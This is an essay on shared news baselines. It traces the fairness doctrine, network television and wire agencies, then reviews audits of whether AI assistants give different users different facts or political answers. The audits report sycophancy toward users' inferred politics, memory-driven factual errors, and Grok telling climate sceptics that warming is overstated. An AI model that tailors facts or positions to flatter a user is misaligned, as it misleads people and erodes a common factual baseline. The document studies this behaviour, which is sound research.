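The government could control radio in a way it could not control newspapers. Broadcasters used a limited number of frequencies, so officials could attach conditions to each licence. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule*, the Federal Radio Commission held in 1929 that the public interest required "ample play for the free and fair competition of opposing views". The Communications Act of 1934 created the equal time rule, which is still in force and requires a station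 that gives airtime to one candidate to offer it to the others.

Regulators and broadcasters at first limited conflict by keeping people off the air. Father Charles Coughlin, who had some 16 million listeners, excused the Nazi attacks on German Jews in November 1938. The following July, the National Association of Broadcasters barred stations from selling time for controversial subjects outside election campaigns, which permanently removed Coughlin and others like him from the air. In 1941, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned stations from taking sides in controversies.

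The fairness doctrine of 1949 required balance from stations instead of silence. A station had to cover controversial public issues and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. It did not have to match what other stations reported, but a listener who stayed loyal to one station would at least hear the opposing case, as Mullainathan and Shleifer's "conscientious reader" does by buying two papers.

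The FCC sometimes enforced the fairness doctrine. In the *Red Lion* case of 1969, the Supreme Court upheld the right of the author Fred Cook to answer an attack by a right-wing radio preacher, but five years later it refused to impose a similar right of reply on a newspaper. Anti-smoking campaigners won airtime to answer cigarette advertisements. Activists also used the doctrine against WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that opposed civil rights and eventually lost its licence. Among conservatives, Phyllis Schlafly relied on the doctrine to publicise her campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, and the National Rifle Association supported it well into the 1980s.

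These cases are evidence that particular people got a hearing, but evidence about the wider public is poor. An article in the Virginia Review of Politics (2019) cites one study that found a correlation between the end of the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, the growth of conservative talk radio and the spread of anti-establishment views. It cites another that found Rush Limbaugh's listeners moved to the right between 1992 and 1996. Neither correlation isolates the doctrine's effect. In the same period, music listeners were leaving AM radio for FM, which gave stations another reason to try talk, and cable channels, which did not use the public airwaves, were multiplying.

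The doctrine also had a loophole, because a station owner who feared complaints could avoid controversy. The FCC cited this danger when it decided to stop enforcing the rule. Where stations avoided controversy, listeners of every party heard the same coverage, but it included very little about disputed issues.

### Three networks at the dinner hour

Television reached most American homes within about a decade of the Second World War, and in 1965 the average local market had only three stations. Matthews quotes the historian Charles Ponce de Leon, who describes audience research from the mid-1960s. Of the televisions that were switched on at dinner time, 90 per cent were showing one of the networks' news programmes. A decade later the share was 75 per cent. Both figures leave out homes where the television was off, but no newspaper had ever come close to such an audience.

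Because the networks broadcast at fixed times, a viewer could also assume that colleagues had seen the same bulletin the night before. A newspaper reader could not assume that colleagues had read a wire story printed on page nine.

Campante and Hojman (2010), in *Media and Polarization*, tested whether television brought politics closer together. Stations opened in different places at different times, partly for reasons unconnected with local politics. The government halted the building of stations during the war, and the FCC stopped issuing new licences from 1948 to 1952. Campante and Hojman could therefore compare counties that got television early with similar counties that had to wait. They estimated

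Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δᵣₜ + γTVᵢₜ + βXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the political extremity of county i in year t, and TVᵢₜ is the number of years since television arrived there. A county's extremity is the distance between the left–right score of its member of the House of Representatives, based on votes in Congress, and the average county's score. The term αᵢ accounts for county characteristics that do not change over time, δᵣₜ accounts for changes shared across the county's region that year, Xᵢₜ covers measures such as population and schooling, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation.

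The estimate of γ was −0.0055, so twenty years of television would move a county about 0.11 points closer to the average, roughly one standard deviation. The effect was strongest in the richest and best-educated counties. If television had reduced extremity mainly by drawing uninterested moderates into politics, the effect should have been strongest where people had previously followed the news least. Campante and Hojman conclude that the main cause was the narrower range of content, which made viewers' views more alike. Their weaker evidence on radio supports this, since extremity was lower where people could hear stations affiliated to a national network, but not where they could hear only independent ones. In the published version, *Media and Polarization* (2013), they reach the same conclusion about television and add that it also reduced turnout.

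This is the most careful evidence that any medium reduced political division in the United States, but it concerns how politicians voted. Representatives may converge because their voters share more facts, or because those voters have absorbed the same moderate outlook from comedies and variety shows. Television does not seem to have reduced division by changing newspapers, since Hirano and Snyder found no link between the spread of television and newspapers' partisanship.

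The political scientist Markus Prior, whose book *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) influenced Campante and Hojman, offers a different explanation. When every channel showed news at the same hour, people who cared little about politics watched it anyway and learned something by accident. Cable let them watch something else. Those who kept watching news were more interested in politics and, on average, less moderate. On Prior's account, the electorate can become more polarised without anyone changing their mind, because moderates stop paying attention and vote less.

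Network news lost viewers as cable spread. Cable reached 14 per cent of American homes in 1977 and 46 per cent in 1985, according to Macmillan's *Cable Threatens Broadcasting*. Pew Research Center surveys found that 60 per cent of the public regularly watched a nightly network newscast in 1993, 48 per cent in 1995 and later 42 per cent. Viewers could soon choose partisan political channels too. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) studied how Fox News affected voting by comparing places where it had different channel numbers, since people watch low-numbered channels more. They estimated that the Republican vote rose by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched an extra two and a half minutes a week because of a lower channel number. Cable thus weakened the shared baseline of facts by letting some people avoid the news and giving others a slanted version.

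*Media Competition and News Diets*, by Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, examines how the arrival of network television affected newspapers. Television took readers and advertisers from local papers, which responded by printing less, especially less local news. Americans may therefore have shared more knowledge of Washington while learning less about their own town councils.

### Common facts without neutral newspapers

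American newspapers became neutral at about the same time as their readers acquired common sources, so it is hard to tell whether neutrality was necessary. Other countries had common sources without neutral newspapers.

British newspapers remained openly partisan throughout the twentieth century, but the BBC was the country's only legal broadcaster of television until 1955 and of domestic radio until 1973. Labour and Conservative voters could read opposing papers in the morning and hear the same bulletin in the evening. A drawback was the BBC's caution towards the government. During the General Strike of 1926, it refused to let Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, speak on air.

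The Nordic countries are a clearer test, because party newspapers survived there long after they had faded in the United States. Many Danish towns once had four papers, one for each of the main parties. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, papers of different parties used reports from their country's national news agency, and each country's public broadcaster had a monopoly on radio and television into the 1980s. A Social Democrat and a Conservative might read opposing editorials about a budget but get the same figures from the agency reports and the evening news.

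Journalists in Europe did not necessarily share American ideas about their job. Schudson cites a survey by the communication researcher Wolfgang Donsbach of journalists in the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Sweden, in which Europeans were much more likely than Americans to think it important to champion particular values and ideas. Among people who mainly reported or edited the news, about a sixth of Americans also wrote commentary, compared with more than 60 per cent of Germans.

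News agencies alone did not make newspapers alike. Nalbach's *The Grand Telegraphic Alliance* describes how AP, Reuters in London, Havas in Paris and Wolff in Berlin came to supply the telegraphic news in nearly all papers in their territories between 1870 and 1914, yet French papers remained literary and opinionated. On the whole, the European cases suggest that people can share facts while reading partisan papers if they also have a common source that both sides accept. The evidence for this is how the institutions were organised. Establishing what Danes or Britons of different parties believed would take surveys from the period.

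### Balance, deference and the people left out

The most serious criticism of these arrangements is that they sometimes gave everyone the same falsehood. David Mindich's book *Just the Facts*, which Jonathan Alter reviewed in the Washington Monthly, examines how the *New York Times* covered lynching in the 1890s. In trying to be balanced, the paper condemned the mobs but accepted their claims about the victims' crimes. Ida B. Wells, a journalist born into slavery, examined 728 lynchings and found that only about a third involved even an accusation of rape. A reporter who gave both sides equal weight would have missed this, because it was in the records and not in either side's statements.

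Attribution failed in a similar way in the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy accused officials of being communists. Reporters quoted his charges accurately, which gave false claims a national audience. The press also deferred to presidents. The journalist Carl Sessions Stepp compared ten city newspapers from 1962–63 with the same papers from 1998–99 and found that the older ones were "naively trusting of government" and often gave the official view without a source. Schudson argues that the public's trust was too high in those years, given how readily people accepted official lies about the U-2 spy plane and the war in Vietnam.

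Common news also reflected a narrow range of people. Silcock and colleagues matched the names in their collection of wire reports to biographical records and found that only 4.6 per cent of the identified mentions were of women. Seymour Hersh, who worked for AP from 1962 to 1967, later called its editors "timid on Vietnam" and said he could not have written his exposé of the My Lai massacre for the agency, according to The Intercept (2021). Some of this was a direct result of serving everyone, because an agency that has to satisfy hundreds of editors will avoid stories that many of them would reject.

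Politicians could exploit news organisations' fear of seeming biased. After police attacked protesters at the 1968 Democratic convention, Mayor Richard Daley of Chicago complained of biased coverage and demanded free airtime, and the networks largely gave it to him. Jordan observes that the organisations most committed to neutrality were the easiest to pressure with accusations of bias.

Defenders of objectivity accept most of these examples but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Alter, who had made a career of opinionated journalism, concluded that news organisations needed to separate reporting from commentary more firmly. The television correspondent Christiane Amanpour, whom he quotes, distinguished giving all sides a fair hearing from treating them equally. Lippmann's idea of objectivity as a method supports this distinction, and Wells, unlike the *Times*, was applying that method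 when she counted the cases.

AP also gives a practical reason for forbidding its staff to express political opinions in public. *The War on Objectivity in American Journalism*, an essay in Liberties, quotes AP's explanation that such statements could endanger its reporters around the world. An agency that sells to everybody and sends reporters to foreign wars has more to lose from a reputation for taking sides than a magazine does.

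Journalists also reformed the practice themselves. Schudson and Katherine Fink sampled front pages from three large papers and found that conventional reports of who did what, when and where fell from 85 per cent of stories in 1955 to 47 per cent in 2003, as stories that explained events replaced them. This probably made readers harder to fool. But explaining events takes more judgement than recording them, so two honest papers were also more likely to give different accounts of the same event.

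### How the devices compare

None of this research surveyed Democrats and Republicans of the time about which facts they accepted. The practices and institutions can still be ranked by how strong the evidence is that they presented the same facts to people with different politics.

| Rank | Device | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wire agencies | Millions of matching reports in local papers, and less biased campaign stories in Wisconsin | How often rival party papers ran the same report |
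| 2 | Network television | Audience figures, and the comparison of early and late counties | Whether viewers' factual beliefs converged |
| 3 | Separate news and opinion pages | The fading of partisan coverage while editorials stayed Republican, and the Michigan test | Whether the separation caused the change |
| 4 | Fairness doctrine | Individual cases in which opponents won airtime | Any measured effect on the public |
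| 5 | Ethics codes and accuracy bureaus | Texts and anecdotes | Any measured effect on coverage |

Television reached more people at once than wire agencies did and probably affected politics more. Wire agencies come first because researchers have matched the reports themselves but can only infer what viewers took from a newscast. European public broadcasters might rank as high as American television if anyone had studied them in the same way.

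The two leading arrangements, shared newsgathering and network broadcasting, both depended on there being few suppliers. Gathering news from far away was so expensive that rivals shared the cost, and the number of broadcast channels was limited. The historian Christopher McKnight Nichols, writing in Semafor, attributes impartial news largely to media concentration after the Second World War and sees no natural tendency for such news to return. When cable removed the limit on channels, the networks kept their professional standards but still lost much of their audience.

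## Audits of whether assistants give different users different facts

Historians can compare the party papers of 1872 because copies from both sides survive. An assistant's answers stay in private accounts, so researchers have to generate their own through audits. They ask a model the same question many times, change only the information it has about the user, and measure how much the answers differ. The user is usually a persona, an invented description such as "a retired postal worker who smokes".

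These audits show fairly clearly that a description of the user changes which facts a model selects and how it presents them. The evidence that such descriptions lead a model to state contradictory facts is weaker, because it comes mainly from tests designed to provoke mistakes.

### Five facts for a hundred personas

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), from November 2025, is the broadest of these audits. It tested 25 models on 15 topics, most of them contested in American politics, such as abortion access, gun control and the trade deficit. The 100 personas came from a synthetic collection that the chip company NVIDIA had built to match the American population. Each prompt began with a first-person paragraph giving details such as the user's age, sex, city, job, education and personality, followed by a request for five facts about one topic.

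To compare the answers, software converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. For the lists (3, 1) and (1, 3), for example, it is 6/10, or 0.6. A model's score is its average similarity across personas and topics. Scores ranged from 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for xAI's Grok 4, with a mean of 0.86. Similarity was highest for answers about the trade deficit (0.92) and lowest for answers about housing costs (0.82). Banyas and colleagues suggest that this is because the government publishes standard monthly trade figures, whereas its house-price data include thousands of series.

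Two lists of five facts about the same border, in the same format, would probably score quite high even if they had no facts in common, so a score of 0.86 does not mean that users got 86 per cent of the same facts. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same user can get different answers to the same question. To measure this variation, the researchers used a single persona to ask each model 100 times about the health effects of genetically modified food. In 20 of the 25 models, answers to different personas were less alike than repeated answers to one persona.

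They also compared the people, places and organisations named in each answer, dividing the number of names that two answers share by the number that appear in either. If one answer names Congress, Texas and the Census Bureau and another names Congress, Texas and Mexico, they share two of four names and score 0.5. On this measure, answers differed more across personas in only 14 of the 25 models. If personas had no effect and the models behaved independently, 14 or more models would show this difference by chance about a third of the time, and 20 or more about once in 500 times.

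Banyas and colleagues conclude that personas mostly change emphasis and leave a stable core of names in place. But comparing names is a poor way to tell which facts a user learns. In the invented minimum-wage case, one answer could give only the job losses and another only the fall in poverty, yet if both named the same bill and forecaster, they would count as identical on this measure.

In one example from Banyas and colleagues, personas asked whether the border between the United States and Mexico was secure. Answers from Qwen3-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell into two groups. One group began with enforcement and the work of Customs and Border Protection, and the other with geography, such as the length of the border. The personas who got the enforcement answers had an average age of 39 and were 51 per cent female, while those who got the geography answers had an average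 age of 21 and were 64 per cent female. Banyas and colleagues infer that the model associates age and sex with views on border control. The model may instead have given younger personas answers closer to a school lesson.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave simpler answers to personas under 21, comparing showing documents at the border to showing a library card. This is mainly a difference of tone, but it made the answers' embeddings less alike, so the similarity score cannot distinguish a change of tone from a change of facts.

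The control also covered only one topic and one persona, and a quirk of either could have pushed many models in the same direction. The low score for housing costs may reflect only ordinary variation on a subject with many possible facts. Real users rarely list their job, religion and personality before asking a question, and a model might reasonably read such an introduction as a request for a tailored answer. The researchers did not check whether the facts were true, so a model that gave everyone the same five falsehoods would have scored well.

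### Counting what each user is told

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance which facts to look for. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues did this in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) for advice on quitting smoking, where official medical guidelines exist. In April and May 2026, they put four questions to six models as twelve personas, ranging from a 16-year-old student to a 68-year-old retired pharmacist. Software then searched each answer for seven kinds of fact, including nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms.

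GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22 per cent of its answers to teenagers and 88 per cent of its answers to 40- and 68-year-olds. Across the six models, the gap between teenagers and adults ranged from 32 to 67 percentage points. Some of this gap has a medical reason, since American regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. Five of the six models also gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices, which is harder to justify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave experts an average of 2.7 of the seven facts and novices 4.2. The models may have assumed that a pharmacist already knew the basics. If so, the omission did little harm to a pharmacist but could mislead someone who had overstated their knowledge.

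The personas differed in several ways, so Yousefi and colleagues do not attribute the gaps to age or expertise alone. The 40-year-old expert, for instance, was a lung doctor who smoked in secret. Still, this is the most direct evidence that models select different facts for different people, because the researchers counted the missing facts.

Yousefi and colleagues also tested a remedy, a "factual floor". They instructed the models to give every user the same core facts whenever these were relevant, while adapting tone and vocabulary freely. This narrowed the gap in naming prescription drugs in all six models, by 25 to 62 points. But its effect on the total number of facts varied, and some models gave fewer facts than before. The researchers add that a sensible floor would have to take age into account. Somebody also has to choose the facts for each subject's floor. Doctors can take the list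 from a guideline, but on many political questions people disagree about which facts matter.

### Right without the history, wrong with it

A model can get a fact wrong because it never knew it, or because something about the user led it astray. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, separate the two by defining a personalisation-induced error as a question that a model answers correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it. If x is the question, u the user's history, y* the correct answer and ŷ the model's most likely answer, an error occurs when

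ŷ(x) = y* and ŷ(x, u) ≠ y*

Sun and colleagues' explanation concerns the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text at each stage of processing. Adding a user's history u to the input x shifts the hidden state by v = h(x, u) − h(x). They argue that this shift overlaps with the directions in which the model represents facts, so a push towards the user's interests also pushes the model away from the correct answer. If the shift were at right angles to those directions, the history could change the style of an answer without changing its facts.

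In support, they found that the history shifted the final hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, further when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because a wrong answer usually contains different words from a right one, and different words produce different hidden states whatever caused the mistake.

Their benchmark contains 1,000 questions for 500 users with long chat histories. Half the questions concern the user and need the history, and half are general-knowledge questions that require several facts. The researchers chose general-knowledge questions that resembled each user's past conversations but could not be answered from them. They tested three small open models with four methods of supplying the history, and the models answered only 9 to 40 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly. But the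 prompts told the models to answer from the chat history, which did not contain the answer. A commercial assistant that treats memory as background would probably make far fewer mistakes.

Sun and colleagues also simulated how such errors might affect learners. They used two very small models as students and four larger ones as teachers, and kept only questions that the students could not answer alone. Students whose teachers had the chat history scored 10.5 per cent lower on average than students of ordinary teachers. But the ordinary teachers had to explain each answer in detail, as if to a beginner, while the personalised ones had to answer concisely from the history. Shorter explanations may account for some of the difference, and the experiment involved no human learners.

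The proposed repair changes the hidden state while the model is answering. The researchers first find the layer of the model where the history most disturbs the probability of the correct answer. They then train a classifier to estimate, from the hidden state at that layer, the probability p that the history is interfering with the facts. The preferred version replaces the hidden state h′ with

h′ − v, if p ≥ τ

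h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s, if p < τ

Here τ is a threshold and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. The direction s points from hidden states typical of personal questions towards those typical of factual ones. Above the threshold, the method removes the effect of the history at that layer, and below it makes a small adjustment one way or the other.

With the repair, accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose to between 58 and 85 per cent, while accuracy on personal questions fell by less than four points. Most of the gain came from removing the history, since small adjustments alone usually helped little. The method therefore depends on recognising when to ignore the user. This was fairly easy in the benchmark, where personal and factual questions came from different collections and the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart. It would be harder if the restaurant owner asked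 how the wage bill would affect the restaurants, because a good answer needs both the owner's circumstances and the official forecast. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so only the developer could apply it to a closed commercial model.

### Memories in the wrong place

Several teams have tested whether models use memories that are irrelevant to the question. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for what they call cross-domain leakage, in which a memory about one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. The median failure rate was 53 per cent. A separate set of cases paired a memory of a user's belief or trait with a question that called for an objective answer, and the median model gave a sycophantic answer in about 97 per cent of them.

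These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for the combinations of memory and question most likely to cause failures, and counted a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 leaked memories in only 4 per cent of cases, while one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did so in 91 per cent. The memories were clearly responsible, because failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped each user's memories for someone else's.

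Models also often fail to ignore a preference that does not apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm, asks for something to help with sleep and gets fast tracks. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86 per cent of the time, while the four models did so 6 to 38 per cent of the time. A common mistake was to offer only what matched the preference when general suggestions were also appropriate. A similar mistake with news would leave out facts that did not match the user's known interests.

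*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether memory makes a model accept falsehoods. Its 1,700 test items include 100 questions that contain a factual error related to the user's profile. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89 out of 100 for resisting these errors. With memory, it scored between 56 and 62, depending on the memory system. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81 to between 38 and 44. Hu and colleagues also found that the models gave each word of memory, on average, more than twice as much weight as each word of the question.

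When Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories that closely resembled the question, average leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent. But the models then failed to use helpful memories properly in 97 per cent of cases, up from 20 per cent. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, instead sorted the memories under headings such as health, finance and employment. Across seven models, this reduced leakage by about nine percentage points without making helpful memories less useful, but sycophancy stayed at around 95 per cent.

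Headings can keep a medical memory out of an answer about tax. They help much less when the memory concerns the subject of the question, as it often would in politics. The organiser's union work is relevant to a question about wages, so a relevance filter would not remove it.

### Newer models and real histories

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these audits, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *ConsistencyAI*, and nobody seems to have rerun that audit on models from late 2026. Newer models are not necessarily more consistent. Banyas and colleagues found no strong link between a model's consistency and its size or age, and Feng and colleagues found that more capable models were often worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences.

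The best recent evidence is about sources. In October 2026, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested three GPT-6 models and three Claude 5 models with five questions about that year's American midterm elections. For each question, every model got the same ten articles as search results, one of which promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only a short memory about the user changed.

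| Memory about the user | Change in the sources cited |
|---|---|
| Likes a particular publisher | That publisher was among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Republican | Shift to the right, equal to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers |
| Democrat | Small shift to the left, not statistically significant |
| Distrusts mainstream media and suspects problems with the election | Shift to the right as large as for a Republican, and 6 more answers per 100 citing the misleading article |
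| College professor or estate agent | No significant change |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

The houseplant memory was included to check that simply having a memory did not alter the results. The effect may have been smaller for Democrats because the models already cited more left-leaning sources without a memory, which left less room for change. The average for misleading articles does not show the large difference between companies. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 24 per cent of answers without a memory and 54 per cent when the memory mentioned distrust of the media, while the OpenAI models never cited them.

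A change of sources is not necessarily a change of facts, because a model can cite an article to reject it and two publishers may report the same facts. But Hagar's results suggest that memory can make users' sources less alike, whereas wire agencies made newspaper readers' sources more alike. The experiment may understate this effect, because in a live product memory could also influence what the assistant searches for. However, Hagar used his own software, and commercial assistants may respond differently to the much longer memories they store.

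In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a study chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each, and then generated new answers with and without those histories. When models had a summary profile of the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45 per cent more likely to side with the user in personal dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4 became 33 per cent more likely. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. When models explained political topics, participants saw their own views reflected more strongly only if the model had correctly inferred those views.

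This study measured agreement and viewpoint, so it does not show whether the facts changed. It also covered only two weeks on a single chatbot, and an assistant may accumulate much more history over a year of daily use. No one appears to have published an audit of factual answers in real commercial accounts with long histories.

### Which of the five levels differ

The evidence is strongest for selection, since models left out medical facts for some personas and cited different publishers for users with different memories. Differences in tone are also clear. Changes of emphasis are likely, but the border example is the only detailed evidence of them here, and a similarity score cannot separate them from other differences. Jain and colleagues offer limited evidence on political stance, which other researchers have audited more directly.

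The audits show that a user's history can make a model get facts wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The clearest failures came from small or older models, misleading questions, or instructions to rely on the history. On this evidence, a leading assistant that looked up the minimum-wage forecast would be unlikely to tell the organiser that the forecast predicted no job losses. It might well give the owner and the organiser different sources, and it could mention the poverty figure to only one of them. Nobody has tested current assistants on a question like this, where users on opposite sides ask about the same official document.

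## Audits of whether assistants give different users different political answers

An assistant could give the restaurant owner and the union organiser the same forecast and still advise them to vote in opposite ways. Questions such as "should the bill pass?" have no single correct answer, so auditors place each reply on a scale between two sides and check whether replies shift towards the side of the person asking.

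Most of these audits find that assistants adjust their answers to suit users whose politics they know, at least on some topics. One widely discussed newspaper test found instead that chatbots drew people away from the extremes, though this conflicts with the audits less than it seems to.

### Scripted users with randomly assigned politics

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, borrowed a method from economists, who detect discrimination by sending employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting who gets a call back. Timoneda tested six AI systems with scripted users who differed only in their politics.

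Three of the systems were leading commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3), and three were models that anyone can download (Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The five topics were abortion and Catalan independence, which are contested; climate change, which has a scientific consensus; Nazism, which has a moral consensus; and pineapple on pizza, a harmless control. On the first three topics, users' views had five levels, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Some users revealed nothing, which gave Timoneda each system's default answer. There were 50 conversations for every combination, or 7,500 in total.

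In each conversation the user chatted for seven turns and gradually revealed a view. The user then asked, for example, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer without hinting at the one they wanted. Afterwards, on the political topics, the user asked the system to guess their politics on a scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics with five levels, every system's guesses tracked the assigned views, so they all had the information they needed to accommodate the user. In the abortion conversations the user also asked about gun control, which had not come up.

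GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies. They first classified each reply as taking a position, stating one side as plain fact, or refusing. Replies that laid out both sides without choosing counted as refusals. The models then scored all replies except refusals from 0 to 10. They agreed in 94 per cent of cases, and Timoneda excluded the rest. Because the audit also tested these two models, Timoneda repeated the analysis with each as the only judge, and the main results held. A human coder checked 700 replies and was within one point of the models on 78 per cent of them, which is close enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

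### Five speech regimes

Timoneda calls the pattern of a system's political behaviour its speech regime, and writes it as

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

Here u is the user's political identity and t is the topic. The regime determines e, whether the system takes a position; s, the position it takes; and τ, what its replies convey when it takes none. If π is the same for every u, the user's political identity makes no difference, as with a newspaper that prints one edition for everybody. Timoneda distinguishes five types.

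| Speech regime | Whom the system answers | Does the answer change with the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Engager | Most users | Yes |
| Fixed position | Most users | No |
| Selective abstainer | Some users, depending on their politics | It may or may not |
| Conditional engager | Few users | Yes |
| Abstainer | Few users or none | No |

An average score would hide these differences. Suppose an auditor tests three assistants on equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. The first refuses everybody, and the auditor records each refusal as a 5, the midpoint. The second gives everybody a balanced answer that scores 5. The third gives liberals answers that score 9 and conservatives answers that score 1. All three average 5, but only the third gives the two groups opposite advice.

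### Divergence on abortion

On Timoneda's abortion scale, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The averages below cover only replies that took a position.

| System | Replies refused | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average for any group of users | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 | 8.4 | Engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 | 8.2 | Conditional engager |
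| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 | 8.4 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 | 4.1 | Conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate throughout | Moderate throughout | Selective abstainer |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | None | Abstainer |

GPT-5.5 told liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Its default answer scored 6.8. Grok sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist or slightly restrictive replies. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its replies to strongly conservative users, sometimes a liberal one and sometimes a conservative one, and in about 3 per cent of its replies to everyone else.

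The estimates of accommodation are much more certain for GPT-5.5 than for the other models, because the others rarely answered. Claude's estimate is based on 65 replies. To test how much the missing answers could matter, Timoneda gave every refusal the score that would most weaken the result. On abortion, only GPT-5.5 still showed accommodation under this very demanding test.

A high refusal rate does not necessarily harm a shared factual baseline. Gemma's refusals began as long accounts of both sides, and every user got one, which resembles the early Associated Press's practice of sending the same facts to papers of every party. However, Timoneda did not compare the facts in these accounts, so two users' "refusals" could have contained different evidence.

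Some systems also showed a leaning before users asked direct questions. In an analysis that was not originally planned, Timoneda scored the replies to the four turns in which users described their views on abortion. By the last of these turns, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones, and Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3. Both models then declined about three-quarters of the direct questions. A user who got sympathetic replies and then a polite refusal might reasonably conclude that the assistant agreed with them.

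Some systems handled Catalan independence differently from abortion. On independence, Claude refused 96 per cent of the time whatever the user's view, DeepSeek answered and adjusted its answers to suit most users, and Grok opposed independence with every user. On pizza, every system sided with the user to some degree. Timoneda concludes that the systems are able to adapt and that their restraint on politics is a policy, although outsiders cannot tell how much of it developers intended and how much came from training.

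Users would struggle to discover this unequal treatment, because no single conversation contains evidence of it. Someone who gets a refusal, for example, cannot know that another person got an answer.

### Firm answers on settled questions

All six systems condemned Nazism to every user, including those who had spoken warmly of the period. The lowest average for any system and group was 9.6 out of 10, where 10 meant unambiguous condemnation.

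On climate change, five of the six assistants gave the scientific consensus to both sceptics and believers. For GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, the averages for the most sceptical and the most accepting users differed by less than 0.2 points. Gemma never abandoned the consensus, but it took a position in only slightly more than half of its replies to sceptics, compared with at least 96 per cent of those to other users. The results for vaccine safety were similar.

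Grok was the exception. Its default answer scored 9.6, but its replies to the strongest sceptics averaged 6.8. Most of its replies to sceptics accepted that people cause climate change but played down how serious it is. Between a fifth and a third called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Replies to users who accepted the evidence also scored below the default, averaging 8.4, so adapting to users' views does not explain the whole drop. Still, Grok is a current assistant that gave different users contradictory accounts of a factual question, and audits of plain factual answers found little direct evidence of this.

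Grok was also the only system whose answers on gun control followed the user's views on abortion. It inferred a general outlook from one opinion and applied it to a subject the user had not raised.

### One product, two releases

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its replies until the user pressed a second time. It then took a position with 56 per cent of strongly liberal users and 68 per cent of moderately liberal ones, but with few conservatives. Its positions matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives.

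Grok 4.3 answered sooner than the earlier release and gave a position to more of the conservative users. When pressed a second time, it gave one to 62 per cent of moderate conservatives. It still accommodated conservatives, averaging 0.8 for the strongest, but strong liberals now got between 3.9 and 4.7. If refusals count as 5, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72, and an auditor looking only at those averages would miss most of the change.

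The comparison used one judge, and the registered plan did not include the February conversations. The comparison also does not show why Grok changed. The direction of the change fits the aims of xAI's leaders, who have presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they consider too progressive, but the change could also be a side effect of training. Nobody can rerun the earlier test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

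### What a single sentence about the user can do

Timoneda's users revealed their opinions over several turns, but a much smaller cue can have a large effect. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) showed this with survey questions in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They compared six models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. For example, if 80 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans support a policy, and a model supports it in 70 per cent of its answers, the model is closer to the Democrats.

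By default, all six models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 questions that divided the parties most. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent. By the researchers' distance measure, the models moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat.

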